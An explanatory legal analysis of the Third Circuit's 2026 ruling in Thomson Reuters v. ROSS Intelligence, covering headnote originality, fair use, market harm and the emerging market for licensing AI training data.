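# The Third Circuit's recognition of a licensing market for AI training data in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

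## The lawsuit and the four-factor fair use test

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* is a US copyright case about the text that a legal search company used to train its software. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled for Thomson Reuters. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote the opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, for a panel that also included Judges Restrepo and Bove. The panel held that copyright protects the material ROSS took from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, and that the copying was not fair use, the defence that permits some copying without a licence. It found market harm both to Westlaw itself, which ROSS had set out to replace, and to a potential market for licensing this kind of material as AI training data. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked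 Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes the court's finding that this licensing market "is rapidly developing". According to *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (Claims Journal, 2026), the decision was the first by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training.

### Westlaw and its headnotes

Lawyers pay to use Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, which contains judicial opinions, statutes, regulations, treatises and the company's own editorial material. The editorial material at issue here is the headnote, a short statement of one point of law in a judicial opinion. Headnotes appear above the opinion on the screen, and clicking one takes the reader to the passage it came from. Under Westlaw's house style, editors keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible, generally follow the court's own language, and include enough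 context for someone who has never seen the opinion to understand the point.

The Supreme Court treated the text of judicial opinions as outside copyright in *Banks v. Manchester* (1888), and Thomson Reuters did not write the opinions. Any copyright in a headnote therefore has to rest on what the editor contributed, and the editor works under instructions to stay close to the judge's words.

That is enough under *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), which holds that a work is original if its author created it independently and with some minimal degree of creativity. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the trial judge, Bibas (2025), compared the editor to a sculptor, who owns the statue because he decided what to cut away, even though nobody owns the block of marble. The Third Circuit reached the same result by pointing to editors' decisions about which legal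 issue a headnote would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to put the point accurately and briefly, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work* (2026) recounts.

On appeal, Law360 reported, ROSS objected to the marble analogy because, on Bibas's reasoning, a sentence with no copyright inside an opinion acquires one when somebody lifts it out. The objection has some force against the reasoning, since Bibas did write that even a word-for-word headnote is original. It affects the result less, because he ruled for Thomson Reuters only on headnotes whose wording clearly departs from the opinion, not on those that merely repeat it.

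ROSS also invoked merger, the doctrine that denies protection when an idea and its expression are too close to separate. Bibas answered that there are many ways to state a point of law. The appeals court's handling of merger has drawn criticism, including in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

### How ROSS trained its search engine

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto started ROSS after entering an IBM competition built around the company's Watson computer. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask questions in plain language instead of using the keyword searches that legal databases had relied on. The software would answer with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, all free of copyright.

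To do this, the program had to learn what makes a passage responsive to a question, so it needed examples of legal questions paired with good and bad answers. ROSS asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS then bought its examples from LegalEase Solutions.

LegalEase and a subcontractor, Morae Global, produced roughly 25,000 training memos, which the litigants called Bulk Memos. Each memo contained one legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions in response. The drafters drew on thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. LegalEase gave them a guide that explained how to turn a headnote into a question and warned against simply copying and pasting.

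The real headnotes and questions are under seal, so Bibas invented an example based on *Feist*. In his hypothetical headnote, originality for copyright purposes means independent creation and some minimal creativity. The memo question is whether originality means this, in almost the same words. The sentence in the actual opinion makes the same point but is longer and worded differently. A reader comparing the three can see that the question came from the headnote, not the opinion.

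The drafters then graded the passages under each question as "great" (completely responsive), "good" (mostly responsive), "topical" (somewhat responsive) or "irrelevant" (not responsive). Every memo had to include at least one passage of each kind. The great passage was most often the one Westlaw had already linked to the headnote. A headnote could therefore give ROSS both the wording of a question and a pointer to its best answer, and the infringement ruling rests on the wording.

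ROSS converted the memos into machine-readable numerical data about the relationships among legal words. Its lawyer told the trial court that the company used 80 per cent of the memos for initial training and 20 per cent for later validation. From these examples, the program learned patterns linking kinds of questions to the passages that answer them, and it could then apply those patterns to new questions.

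The finished search engine was non-generative AI, meaning it retrieved existing text rather than writing its own. Customers who typed in a question got extracts from public judicial opinions and never saw a headnote. This helped ROSS in court, but not enough for it to win.

### What the headnote counts measure

Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of infringing 21,787 headnotes, the Key Number System (Westlaw's numbered index of legal topics) and the editorial decisions in 500 judicial opinions. On appeal, ROSS put the number of headnotes at about 25,000, roughly one per memo, out of some 28 million in existence. It argued that this share, less than a tenth of one per cent, was a sign that it had copied for a transformative purpose.

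Thomson Reuters sought a ruling without trial on only two batches of the 21,787 headnotes. For one batch, of 5,367 headnotes, it argued that ROSS had in effect conceded the point by leaving them off a list of headnotes that quote opinions verbatim or nearly so. Bibas left that batch for trial because the omission might show that the headnotes differ from the opinions, but could not show that anyone at LegalEase had copied them.

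The evidence for the other batch, of 2,830 headnotes, was much stronger and came from ROSS's own expert. She reported that the memo questions closely resembled these headnotes and that the headnotes differed significantly from the underlying opinions. She had put 3,384 headnotes in this category, but the parties disagreed about whether valid registrations still covered 554 of them. Bibas compared each question, headnote and opinion, and found that for 2,243 headnotes the copying was so obvious that no reasonable jury could find otherwise.

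Thomson Reuters has won on infringement for 2,243 headnotes, about a tenth of those it complained of. That figure is provisional because Bibas left it to a jury to decide whether some of the copyrights had expired. It also doesn't measure how many headnotes ROSS used. Bibas did not resolve infringement of the others for either side.

### The four factors

Fair use can excuse the copying of protected material. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors courts must consider, and Bibas found that two favored each side.

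1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Bibas gave this to Thomson Reuters, because ROSS used the headnotes commercially to build a research tool that competed with Westlaw.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. This went to ROSS, because headnotes take some creativity but far less than a novel or a painting.
3. The amount and substantiality of the portion used, in relation to the whole work. This also went to ROSS, because it never put the headnotes in front of the public.
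4. The "effect of the use upon the potential market for or value of the ...". Bibas gave this to Thomson Reuters, because ROSS meant its product as a market substitute for Westlaw and had not disproved harm to a potential market for AI training data.

Each side won two factors, but courts weigh the four together, and the first and fourth usually count most. The Supreme Court called the fourth the single most important in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a case about a magazine that printed extracts from President Ford's unpublished memoirs. Fair use is an affirmative defence, which the party that copied has to prove, so limited evidence on whether a market existed counted against ROSS.

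Bibas found the first factor the hardest. It depends largely on whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original's. ROSS argued that its copying was only an intermediate step toward a product that contained no headnotes, and it had credible precedents to support this. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), for example, a company copied a console maker's code to make its own games run on the console, and the court held that this was fair use.

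Bibas distinguished these cases on two grounds. They concerned computer code, which is functional in a way that prose is not, and the copying in them was necessary to reach the code's underlying ideas. Nobody needed Westlaw's headnotes to access the law. ROSS could have written its own questions, or paid LegalEase to write them from the opinions. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content*, Thomson Reuters made the same point on appeal, arguing that ROSS already had the opinions and could have built its product from them.

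Bibas had found ROSS's use not transformative at all. The Third Circuit allowed that training an AI program was arguably a slightly different use, and called it "minimally transformative at best", in a passage that TechSpot quotes. ROSS still lost on this point because the training served a product with much the same purpose as Westlaw.

### From the 2020 complaint to the 2026 ruling

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in the federal district court in Delaware in 2020, alleging copyright infringement and interference with contract. ROSS shut down its platform in January 2021, blaming the cost of the litigation, Claims Journal notes, but it continued to defend the suit.

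Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge, heard the case as a trial judge by special assignment. Both sides asked him for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. A judge may grant it only if no material fact is genuinely in dispute and the law entitles the requesting party to win, and must read the evidence in the other party's favour. In 2023 Bibas largely refused Thomson Reuters's request. He thought a jury should decide whether the headnotes were original, which he then thought depended on how far they overlapped with the opinions. He also left fair use to the jury, including whether Thomson Reuters would use or sell its headnotes as training data.

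While preparing for the trial, which was due in August 2024, Bibas reviewed the materials and decided that his earlier ruling had not gone far enough. He postponed the trial and invited new motions. On February 11, 2025, he reversed himself on both originality and fair use. He thought the parties no longer disagreed about any fact that mattered to fair use, so he could decide the issue himself by applying the law to the agreed facts. He rejected every defence ROSS had raised. The judgment was partial because he found infringement only for the 2,243 headnotes and left the others for trial.

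At the request of both sides, Bibas certified two questions to the Third Circuit for interlocutory appeal: whether the headnotes and the Key Number System are original as a matter of law, and whether ROSS's use of the headnotes was fair. The losing side in an American federal court must ordinarily wait for the whole case to end before it can appeal. An interlocutory appeal lets a higher court settle an important legal question sooner, which can save the parties a trial based on a legal error.

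For the purposes of the appeal, ROSS no longer contested that LegalEase and Morae Global had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for their actions. It never briefed the originality of the Key Number System, so the panel did not address that issue.

The Third Circuit heard oral argument on June 11, 2026. ROSS's lawyer opened with *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the same court had decided that April, and said it required the panel to reverse on fair use (Third Circuit, 2026). He also warned that the district court's ruling called into question the core technology of the AI revolution. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges spent much of the session on whether ROSS had built a market substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative.

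The Third Circuit affirmed Bibas's order on September 29 but at first kept its reasons under seal. In the opinion it later released, Montgomery-Reeves described the matter as "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which an aspiring direct competitor had used Thomson Reuters's materials for a highly similar purpose.

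## Defining the existing market and proving harm to Westlaw

A court must define the market for Thomson Reuters's work before it can decide whether ROSS harmed that market. According to the Third Circuit's transcript of the June 2026 argument, Judge Restrepo interrupted ROSS's lawyer a few sentences into his opening to ask about market harm, the fourth fair use factor: "Talk to me about Factor 4". A day earlier, Jahner (2026) had written in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the panel's approach to market harm could reveal a lot about the appeal's effect on other AI cases.

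### Headnotes or legal research platforms

ROSS argued that the relevant market was for headnotes themselves. Lawyers get headnotes as part of a Westlaw subscription and don't buy them separately, so on this view there was no headnote market for ROSS to harm. Thomson Reuters defined the market as legal research platforms, which lawyers pay for. ROSS sold one too, so on this view the two companies competed for the same customers.

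The choice nearly decides the issue. Under section 107, courts consider the market for "the copyrighted work", so the relevant market depends largely on what the work is. Bibas found infringement headnote by headnote, which helps ROSS. But Thomson Reuters's registered copyright covers Westlaw and its content, as Montgomery-Reeves noted, and the headnotes are only part of that content. If the work is all the editorial material, its market is the market for Westlaw subscriptions.

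Even if each headnote counts as a separate work, ROSS's definition creates a problem for the large amount of copyrighted material that publishers sell only in bundles. A newspaper may never sell its obituaries separately, for example. Under ROSS's definition, somebody could copy those obituaries to start a rival newspaper and then argue that obituaries have no market.

Thomson Reuters's definition also has a problem, because Westlaw subscribers pay for many things the company doesn't own, above all judicial opinions, and for things that a copyright in headnotes can't protect, such as convenient search. A rival could therefore win customers from Westlaw without copying its editors' work. This makes it uncertain what caused the harm, but it isn't a good reason to look for the harm in a market where nobody trades.

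In 2025 Bibas defined the existing market as legal research platforms and thought the choice obvious, though he had been less sure two years before. Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025), lawyers at the firm Hunton, recount that he first considered whether ROSS's use served a different purpose by creating a new research platform. *Court Rules That Developer’s Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, lists whether ROSS truly competed with Westlaw among the concerns that led him to leave the fourth factor to a jury.

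That earlier doubt was reasonable. ROSS answered questions with passages from judicial opinions, whereas Westlaw also has statutes, regulations and treatises. A law firm could sensibly have paid for both and used ROSS for a quick first search. In that case, a sale by ROSS would not have cost Westlaw any revenue.

The Third Circuit sided with Thomson Reuters. Montgomery-Reeves counted ROSS among Westlaw's competitors "in the legal-research industry", and the court found harm to Westlaw itself as a platform. According to *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Sterne Kessler, ROSS conceded at oral argument that the two products were "at some level" the same for a user, but had trouble explaining why its copying was still fair.

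### The evidence of substitution

Most of the evidence that ROSS was a market substitute came from ROSS itself. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the company "did not hide its intention" to compete. It ran advertisements comparing its platform directly with Westlaw and offered the platform at prices "in line with" Westlaw's. *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025), Thomson Reuters's main appeal brief, cites one advertisement with the words "ROSS or Westlaw?" ROSS's executives hoped their product would be a substitute, and some law firms did switch.

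Thomson Reuters' *Appellee’s Briefing Regarding American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), a shorter brief filed a month before the argument, cites testimony by ROSS's chief executive that ROSS had urged customers to leave Westlaw and that some had done so. That testimony makes it hard for ROSS to ask for a trial over whether customers switched.

The advertisements, the prices and the executives' hopes show which market ROSS thought it was in. They are good evidence for Thomson Reuters's market definition, since a company that advertises its product by asking customers to choose between it and another is treating the two as alternatives. They are weaker evidence of harm, because many start-ups try to replace a dominant company without ever taking a customer from it.

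In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Matthew Sag (2025), a law professor who studies fair use, criticised Bibas for treating the fourth factor as supreme. But he thought the finding on that factor "may not be entirely unreasonable" because ROSS explicitly meant to compete.

The only evidence of an actual effect is that some firms switched from Westlaw to ROSS, and it is thin. Neither Montgomery-Reeves's statement of the facts nor Thomson Reuters's shorter brief gives the number of firms that switched, the length of their contracts or the revenue Westlaw lost. The courts had no measure of the lost sales. It is also unclear why the firms switched, which matters a great deal to ROSS's best argument.

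### Why a likely effect can be enough

Courts don't require a count of lost sales, because the fourth factor covers the potential market as well as the existing one. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), about home video recorders, the Supreme Court explained that requiring owners to show actual present harm would leave them with no defence against predictable damage. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), about a rap parody of a Roy Orbison song, the Court told lower courts to look beyond the particular defendant and ask what would happen if similar conduct became unrestricted and widespread.

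If the law instead required a large actual loss, an owner who sued promptly would be worse off than one who waited for the damage to build up. ROSS was a young company when Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and it closed its platform the following January, so any count of lost subscriptions would cover a few years of a start-up's sales.

In *Harper & Row*, the case about President Ford's memoirs, the Supreme Court had direct proof of harm from the copying. *Time* magazine had agreed to pay for the right to print extracts, and it refused to pay the remaining $12,500 after *The Nation* printed extracts of its own. Nobody has identified a comparable payment that Westlaw lost to ROSS, so the case for harm depends more on prediction.

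Applying the *Campbell* test to ROSS means imagining many search companies that write their training questions from Westlaw's headnotes and sell the resulting search tools to law firms. Westlaw would probably lose far more customers to them than it lost to ROSS. The test scales up any harm the copying does, but it can't show that the copying caused the losses. If firms left Westlaw because ROSS had a better way to search, then the larger losses to many companies like ROSS would also come mostly from ordinary competition.

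Thomson Reuters also claimed an injury to Westlaw separate from lost customers. It argued that ROSS had reduced the value of the headnotes by ending Thomson Reuters's exclusive ability to train its own AI on them. Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train a Westlaw search function called WestSearch Plus. The argument relies on the statute's reference to the "value" of a work as well as its market.

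But after ROSS copied the headnotes, Thomson Reuters could still train on them as before. It lost only an advantage over a rival, which makes the supposed loss hard to separate from the competition between the two platforms. Bibas didn't rely on that loss. He wrote that it did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own search tools.

### Who has to prove harm or its absence

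The thin evidence hurt ROSS more than Thomson Reuters because ROSS had the burden of proof. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court warned that a defendant would have difficulty proving fair use without favourable evidence about the relevant markets. *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix* (2020) concerned a book that combined Dr. Seuss with *Star Trek*. The trial judge had put the burden of proof on market harm on the copyright owner, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, corrected that error.

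At summary judgment, a judge must read the evidence in favour of the party resisting the ruling, so ROSS got the benefit of every reasonable inference on fair use. But an inference needs some evidence behind it. A party that will have to prove something at trial can't survive summary judgment by pointing out that its opponent hasn't disproved it. Under *Celotex v. Catrett* (1986), the opponent can win by showing that the evidence is missing. Thomson Reuters therefore didn't need a study of lost sales, because ROSS had the burden of offering evidence from which a jury could find that its product had not harmed Westlaw and was not likely to.

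In Bibas's view, ROSS had no such evidence. He wrote that even with all the facts taken in its favour, ROSS "meant to compete with Westlaw by developing a market substitute". Maynard and colleagues summarise him as finding that ROSS intended to compete and "failed to prove otherwise". Thomson Reuters made the same argument on appeal, writing that a company that had advertised its product as a replacement for Westlaw could not show "a lack of substitution risk".

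ROSS might have met the burden by showing that most of its customers kept their Westlaw subscriptions, or that those who left would have left anyway. An expert could also have trained a second version of the search engine on questions written without the headnotes and compared the two.

ROSS, a start-up, had to prove that it had not harmed Westlaw's business, although Thomson Reuters held the subscription records. The parties had been through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, and this reduces any apparent unfairness. A defendant can win the case without winning the fourth factor, but ROSS had also lost the first, so it badly needed a good result on the fourth.

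### Whether lawful competition explains the lost customers

ROSS's customers never saw a headnote, as ROSS Intelligence (2025) stressed in its petition for the Third Circuit to hear the appeal. A law firm that moved to ROSS got public documents and a new way to search them, neither of which Thomson Reuters owns. Thomson Reuters does own the wording of its headnotes, but no customer could have left Westlaw to get that wording from ROSS, because ROSS didn't supply it.

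If this is right, the lost customers show only that ROSS was a competitor, which is legal. Copyright protects owners only from competition that uses their expression.

Courts have accepted this kind of argument before. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York considered Google's scanning of millions of books for a search service that showed short snippets. The judges accepted that authors would lose some sales because of the snippets, but thought most of those losses would come from readers who wanted a single fact, such as a date, and copyright doesn't protect facts.

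A closer comparison is *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix copied Sony's PlayStation software while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer, but the finished program contained none of Sony's code. The Ninth Circuit recognised that Sony might sell fewer consoles as a result but still treated Connectix as a legitimate competitor.

The scale of the proven infringement also helps ROSS somewhat. Bibas found that ROSS infringed 2,243 headnotes, and LegalEase wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with one question. If each of those headnotes went into a separate memo, roughly 9 per cent of the training examples involved proven infringement. It would be surprising if that share explained why a law firm changed its research service. The true share may be much higher, however, because Bibas never decided whether ROSS infringed the other headnotes.

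Thomson Reuters's reply focuses on how ROSS built the product. Section 107 concerns the effect of "the use", and the use in this case was copying headnotes to train a search engine, which happened before customers saw the product. In Bibas's 2025 opinion, the US District Court for the District of Delaware said that ROSS "built its competing product" from memos that LegalEase had built from headnotes. On this account, it makes little difference that the headnotes had disappeared by the time the product went on sale, because ROSS had already used them to train the search engine it sold to Westlaw's customers.

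The evidence about the memos supports this. Headnotes gave the drafters "an easy way" to frame questions, according to a record passage that Montgomery-Reeves quotes. Thomson Reuters had paid lawyers to pick out points of law and state them concisely, and ROSS benefited from that labour without paying Thomson Reuters. A rival that saves money this way can enter the market sooner or spend more on sales. Either could draw customers away from Westlaw, even if none of them learns how the rival trained its software.

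ROSS also argued that it had created an "entirely new product". Thomson Reuters answered that the test is whether the copier's purpose matches the original's, not whether the product is new, because fair use cases often involve new products. This argument mainly concerns the first factor, but it also weakens ROSS's use of *Connectix*. The judges in that case called the defendant a legitimate competitor partly because they had already found its program transformative, so a defendant whose use has been found not transformative can't rely on the case in the same way.

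ROSS's expert admitted that the company could have created the legal analysis it needed without copying Westlaw. Thomson Reuters relied on this admission to show that the copying was unnecessary, but it also helps ROSS on the question of market harm. If ROSS could have written equally good questions itself, it could have built much the same search engine and won much the same customers without infringing. The copying would then have harmed Westlaw only to the extent that it let ROSS enter the market earlier or with more money to spend. That harm is probably less than the full value of the accounts that switched.

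The lawful-competition argument is strongest on the size of the harm. The published accounts of the evidence don't connect any particular customer's departure to the headnotes, and lawyers might have liked ROSS for other obvious reasons, such as being able to ask questions in plain English. Thomson Reuters's reply is strongest on whether there was any harm. ROSS chose to use the headnotes because they made its product easier to build, which probably gave it some advantage in competing with Thomson Reuters.

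ROSS had the burden of proof, so it had to separate the effect of copying the headnotes from the effect of its own engineering. If nobody can tell how much of its success came from the headnotes, the uncertainty counts against ROSS.

### The comparison with ASTM v. UpCodes

Nearly six months before it ruled against ROSS, the Third Circuit ruled in favor of another research platform, UpCodes, which runs a searchable online database of building codes. The American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM) writes technical standards for the building industry, among others. Building codes incorporate some of these standards, which become part of the law once a government adopts the code. UpCodes posted the incorporated standards without ASTM's permission.

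ASTM asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have made UpCodes take the standards down while the lawsuit continued. The trial court refused, and on April 7, 2026 the Third Circuit affirmed, holding that UpCodes was likely to succeed with its fair use defence. Three of the four fair use factors favoured UpCodes and the fourth was equivocal, according to the summary in the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc*.

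UpCodes copied far more openly than ROSS, reproducing whole standards and showing them to the public. The panel thought this reasonable because the law had incorporated the standards in full. It also allowed UpCodes to copy explanatory notes and appendices that nobody was legally bound to follow, since these help people understand and comply with the rules (Legal Tech Monitor, *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely*, 2026).

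The panel found the evidence of market harm too limited to favour either side. It wasn't clear that subscribers were leaving ASTM for UpCodes. Many of the standards in the law were old editions, which raised doubts about the strength of their market. The US Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) quotes the panel as having "no insight" into how much of ASTM's revenue came from standards incorporated into law. The judges weighed this uncertain loss against a "clear and significant" public benefit in making the law available. They accepted that the public could also suffer if lost income stopped ASTM from updating its standards.

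On April 27, the Third Circuit ordered both sides in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH, et al v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) to explain within 14 days, in no more than seven pages, what effect *UpCodes* had on ROSS's appeal. Both filed on May 11, and each said the decision supported its position, according to a report on the website Xira.

The comparison helps ROSS in one way. UpCodes displayed entire standards, which readers could use in place of ASTM's copies, yet the court wasn't convinced of market harm and found the fourth factor equivocal. Nobody could read Westlaw's headnotes on ROSS, so it is fair to ask why the factor should weigh more heavily against ROSS.

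Thomson Reuters answered in its brief that UpCodes had to copy text that had become law in order to tell people what the law was, while ROSS already had the law and copied editors' analysis of it. UpCodes also made the standards available free, under a "freemium" model that charges only for extra features, whereas ROSS had no free version. On market harm, Thomson Reuters contrasted ASTM's failure to show cancelled subscriptions with the testimony that some firms had left Westlaw for ROSS.

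The stage of each case also matters. A judge considering a preliminary injunction makes a prediction early in the case, from incomplete evidence. The *UpCodes* panel acknowledged that "many important questions remain unanswered", so ASTM may still prove a serious loss. Bibas ruled after discovery, when ROSS had already had a chance to collect evidence about the market.

These differences explain most, but not all, of the contrast. The *UpCodes* panel noted that it lacked revenue figures, and Montgomery-Reeves gave none for Westlaw when she set out the facts. The defendant had the burden of proof in both cases. Yet a gap in the evidence left the fourth factor undecided in *UpCodes*, while ROSS lost on that factor without any measurement of Westlaw's losses. The testimony about switching and ROSS's open ambition to replace Westlaw partly explain this. Sterne Kessler thought *UpCodes* might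 be a "double-edged sword" for ROSS, because the decision rested on ASTM's failure to prove that UpCodes had usurped its market, and Thomson Reuters had more concrete evidence.

Some critics think *UpCodes* was wrongly decided. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* that free copies of ASTM's standards plainly harm a business that depends on licensing them, and that the panel ignored what would happen if others did the same. On that view, the two decisions are hard to reconcile because the court was too lenient with UpCodes, so the comparison does not help ROSS.

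The public benefit may be the better explanation. The *UpCodes* judges could tolerate some uncertainty about ASTM's losses because people need to read the laws that bind them. ROSS could argue that its search engine made the law easier to find, but the opinions were already free to read. Bibas wrote in 2025 that the public has no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law. Without a comparable public benefit, even modest evidence that Westlaw was losing customers could decide the fourth factor against ROSS.

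## Proving a potential market for AI training data

Thomson Reuters's other claim of market harm was that ROSS had damaged a market for licenses to train AI systems on material like its headnotes. This claim did not depend on Westlaw losing customers. Thomson Reuters had no such licensees for the headnotes, and it had turned away the one company known to have asked. The claim therefore depended on a legal test for markets that an owner hasn't entered, and on some evidence that this market was more than hypothetical.

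### Which markets an owner can claim before entering them

Section 107 covers the "potential" market for a work, but courts can't read that to include every use someone might pay for. If they did, every unlicensed copy would harm the market for licenses to make that copy. Whether a lost license fee should count as harm at all is a separate dispute. Courts that do count it use two formulas to limit which potential markets qualify.

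In *Campbell*, the case about 2 Live Crew's rap parody, the Supreme Court limited potential markets for derivative uses, meaning new works based on the original, to those that creators "would in general develop or license others to develop". The Court was addressing criticism such as parody. Songwriters seldom license people to mock their songs, so a parodist who doesn't pay for a license hasn't harmed any market that songwriters would have supplied.

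The words "in general" matter a great deal to Thomson Reuters. Under them, a court considers what owners of such works would usually do, so one owner's reluctance doesn't settle the question. The test also covers an owner that develops the use on its own and never sells a licence.

The other formula, "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets", comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), decided by the federal appeals court in New York. Scientists at the oil company Texaco photocopied research journal articles for their own files, and the court considered eight articles that one researcher had copied. The publishers sold subscriptions and had traditionally done little business in single articles. But the Copyright Clearance Center, set up by publishers and others, already sold companies permission to photocopy. Over a dissent, the court counted the lost fees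 against Texaco, but it limited owners to fees from markets that fit the formula.

Licensing headnotes for AI training is plainly not a traditional market, and "reasonable" is too vague to decide much. Thomson Reuters therefore has to argue that the market is "likely to be developed". That prediction is harder to make than the one in *Texaco*, where the judges could point to the Copyright Clearance Center, which already collected licensing fees.

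### From a jury question in 2023 to a developing market in 2026

In 2023 Judge Bibas left the fourth fair use factor to a jury. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, one reason was doubt about whether Thomson Reuters intended to license its headnotes for AI training. That question concerns one company's plans, so it is narrower than the question in *Campbell*. ROSS had a decent chance of winning on it because it could have told the jury about its own failed attempt to get a licence.

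By February 2025, Bibas thought it obvious that "data to train legal AIs" was a potential market. It no longer mattered to him what Thomson Reuters itself had done with the headnotes. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) quotes his conclusion that the effect on a potential market for AI training data "is enough". Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that ROSS lost the point because it had not offered enough evidence that there was no potential market for licensing training data.

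Bibas called the potential market for AI training data "obvious" but cited no licence, price or prospective buyer. Sag complained that the opinion "barely engages with the relevant caselaw", which is a fair criticism of its treatment of the potential market. The judges in *Texaco* had explained at length why photocopying licences were a workable business, while Bibas gave the training-data market a few sentences. He did acknowledge that others might disagree. Stevens & Lee note that he called the controlling law "unclear" and the questions "novel and difficult" when he sent the case to the Third Circuit.

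On appeal, Thomson Reuters argued the licensing claim separately from the injuries to Westlaw, as the law firm Baker Botts explained in July 2026. Outside groups supported the claim. In a brief with the Writers Guild of America West, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity accused ROSS of "licensing-market destruction", although ROSS had stopped selling its product more than four years earlier.

The Third Circuit judges seemed less comfortable than Bibas with relying on the burden of proof. According to Sterne Kessler, they questioned at the June 2026 argument whether the analysis of market harm should depend on it at all. That may explain why the court apparently gave its own reasons for recognizing the market.

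Mills gives the fullest account of those reasons, quoting the court as finding a developing market for "licensing headnotes as text to train AI". In support of the finding, Mills writes that Thomson Reuters was already using the headnotes to train its own AI products, and that the absence of licences to third parties did not disprove that a market existed.

Mills is not an ideal authority for this, because the same article says the Third Circuit affirmed a ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a California case that was outside that court's reach and ended in a settlement. The point about Thomson Reuters's own training is reliable because Montgomery-Reeves includes it in her statement of the facts. The remark about third-party licences is less certain until it can be matched to the text of the opinion.

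If Mills quotes the court correctly, the description of the market changed again on appeal. Bibas had in mind data for legal AI in general, but the Third Circuit referred to headnotes. A court that defines the market broadly will find many deals, though few that resemble a licence for headnotes. A court that defines it narrowly will have a market that matches the disputed material exactly but contains no sales.

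### Thomson Reuters's own use of the headnotes

The best evidence of a potential market from inside Thomson Reuters is WestSearch Plus, the search function it trained on its headnotes. According to Sterne Kessler's account of the argument, Thomson Reuters also told the panel that it began training on the headnotes before ROSS existed.

Thomson Reuters and ROSS both decided that the headnotes were good material for teaching a machine to search case law. This rules out one possible defence, that no publisher would have thought of ROSS's use. It also fits *Campbell*, since an owner that trains its own search tool has developed the use.

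The Third Circuit had already relied on an owner's own use in *Video Pipeline v. Buena Vista Home Entertainment* (2003), and the judges drew an analogy to that case during the argument. Video Pipeline made short previews from Disney films and streamed them to shoppers on retailers' websites. Disney was already putting its own trailers online to attract customers. The court thought that Disney's trailers and Video Pipeline's commercial use of its previews together showed that previews had enough of a market, or enough other value, for the copying to do harm.

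But Disney was showing trailers to the public, and Video Pipeline was showing the public something similar. Westlaw subscribers who use WestSearch Plus receive search results, not training data. Thomson Reuters's use of its own data to train WestSearch Plus shows that the data is useful for training, but not that the company would license it, least of all to a competitor.

There is also a risk of counting the same injury twice. Thomson Reuters earns money from WestSearch Plus through Westlaw subscriptions, and the Third Circuit had already found harm to Westlaw. If ROSS's copying made WestSearch Plus less attractive, the loss would appear as cancelled subscriptions in the existing market. So although the company's own use is good evidence that headnotes have value as training data, it is fairly weak evidence that anyone would trade them.

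### The request that Thomson Reuters refused

Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* recounts that ROSS turned to LegalEase only after Thomson Reuters had declined its request for a licence. Thomson Reuters presented that sequence to the panel as its proof of a potential licensing market. By paying LegalEase for a product made from the same material, ROSS showed that it was willing to spend money, so the potential market had a buyer.

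It is less clear what the money was for. Most of the price was presumably for the drafters' work on the memos, so a court can't infer from it what ROSS would have paid for permission to use the headnotes alone.

The Supreme Court has also been skeptical of this sort of evidence. In *Campbell*, the music publisher Acuff-Rose tried to prove a market for rap versions of its song from two facts: 2 Live Crew had recorded one, and another rap group had asked for a licence. The facts here are similar, with an unlicensed use and a request for permission. The Court found nothing to show that the parody had harmed such a market, and evidence of demand does not establish that harm.

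The bigger difficulty is that Thomson Reuters, the only seller, would presumably have refused any other company building a rival to Westlaw, as it refused ROSS. ROSS could reasonably question whether it harmed a market that had no willing seller.

Courts have generally sided with owners who don't want to sell. In *Salinger v. Random House* (1987), the novelist J. D. Salinger objected to a biography that drew on his unpublished letters. He did not intend to publish them, but the court still counted the effect on their potential value, because he was entitled to change his mind. *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998) concerned a trivia book about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The show's owner had little interest in such books, and the court thought copyright law should respect that choice.

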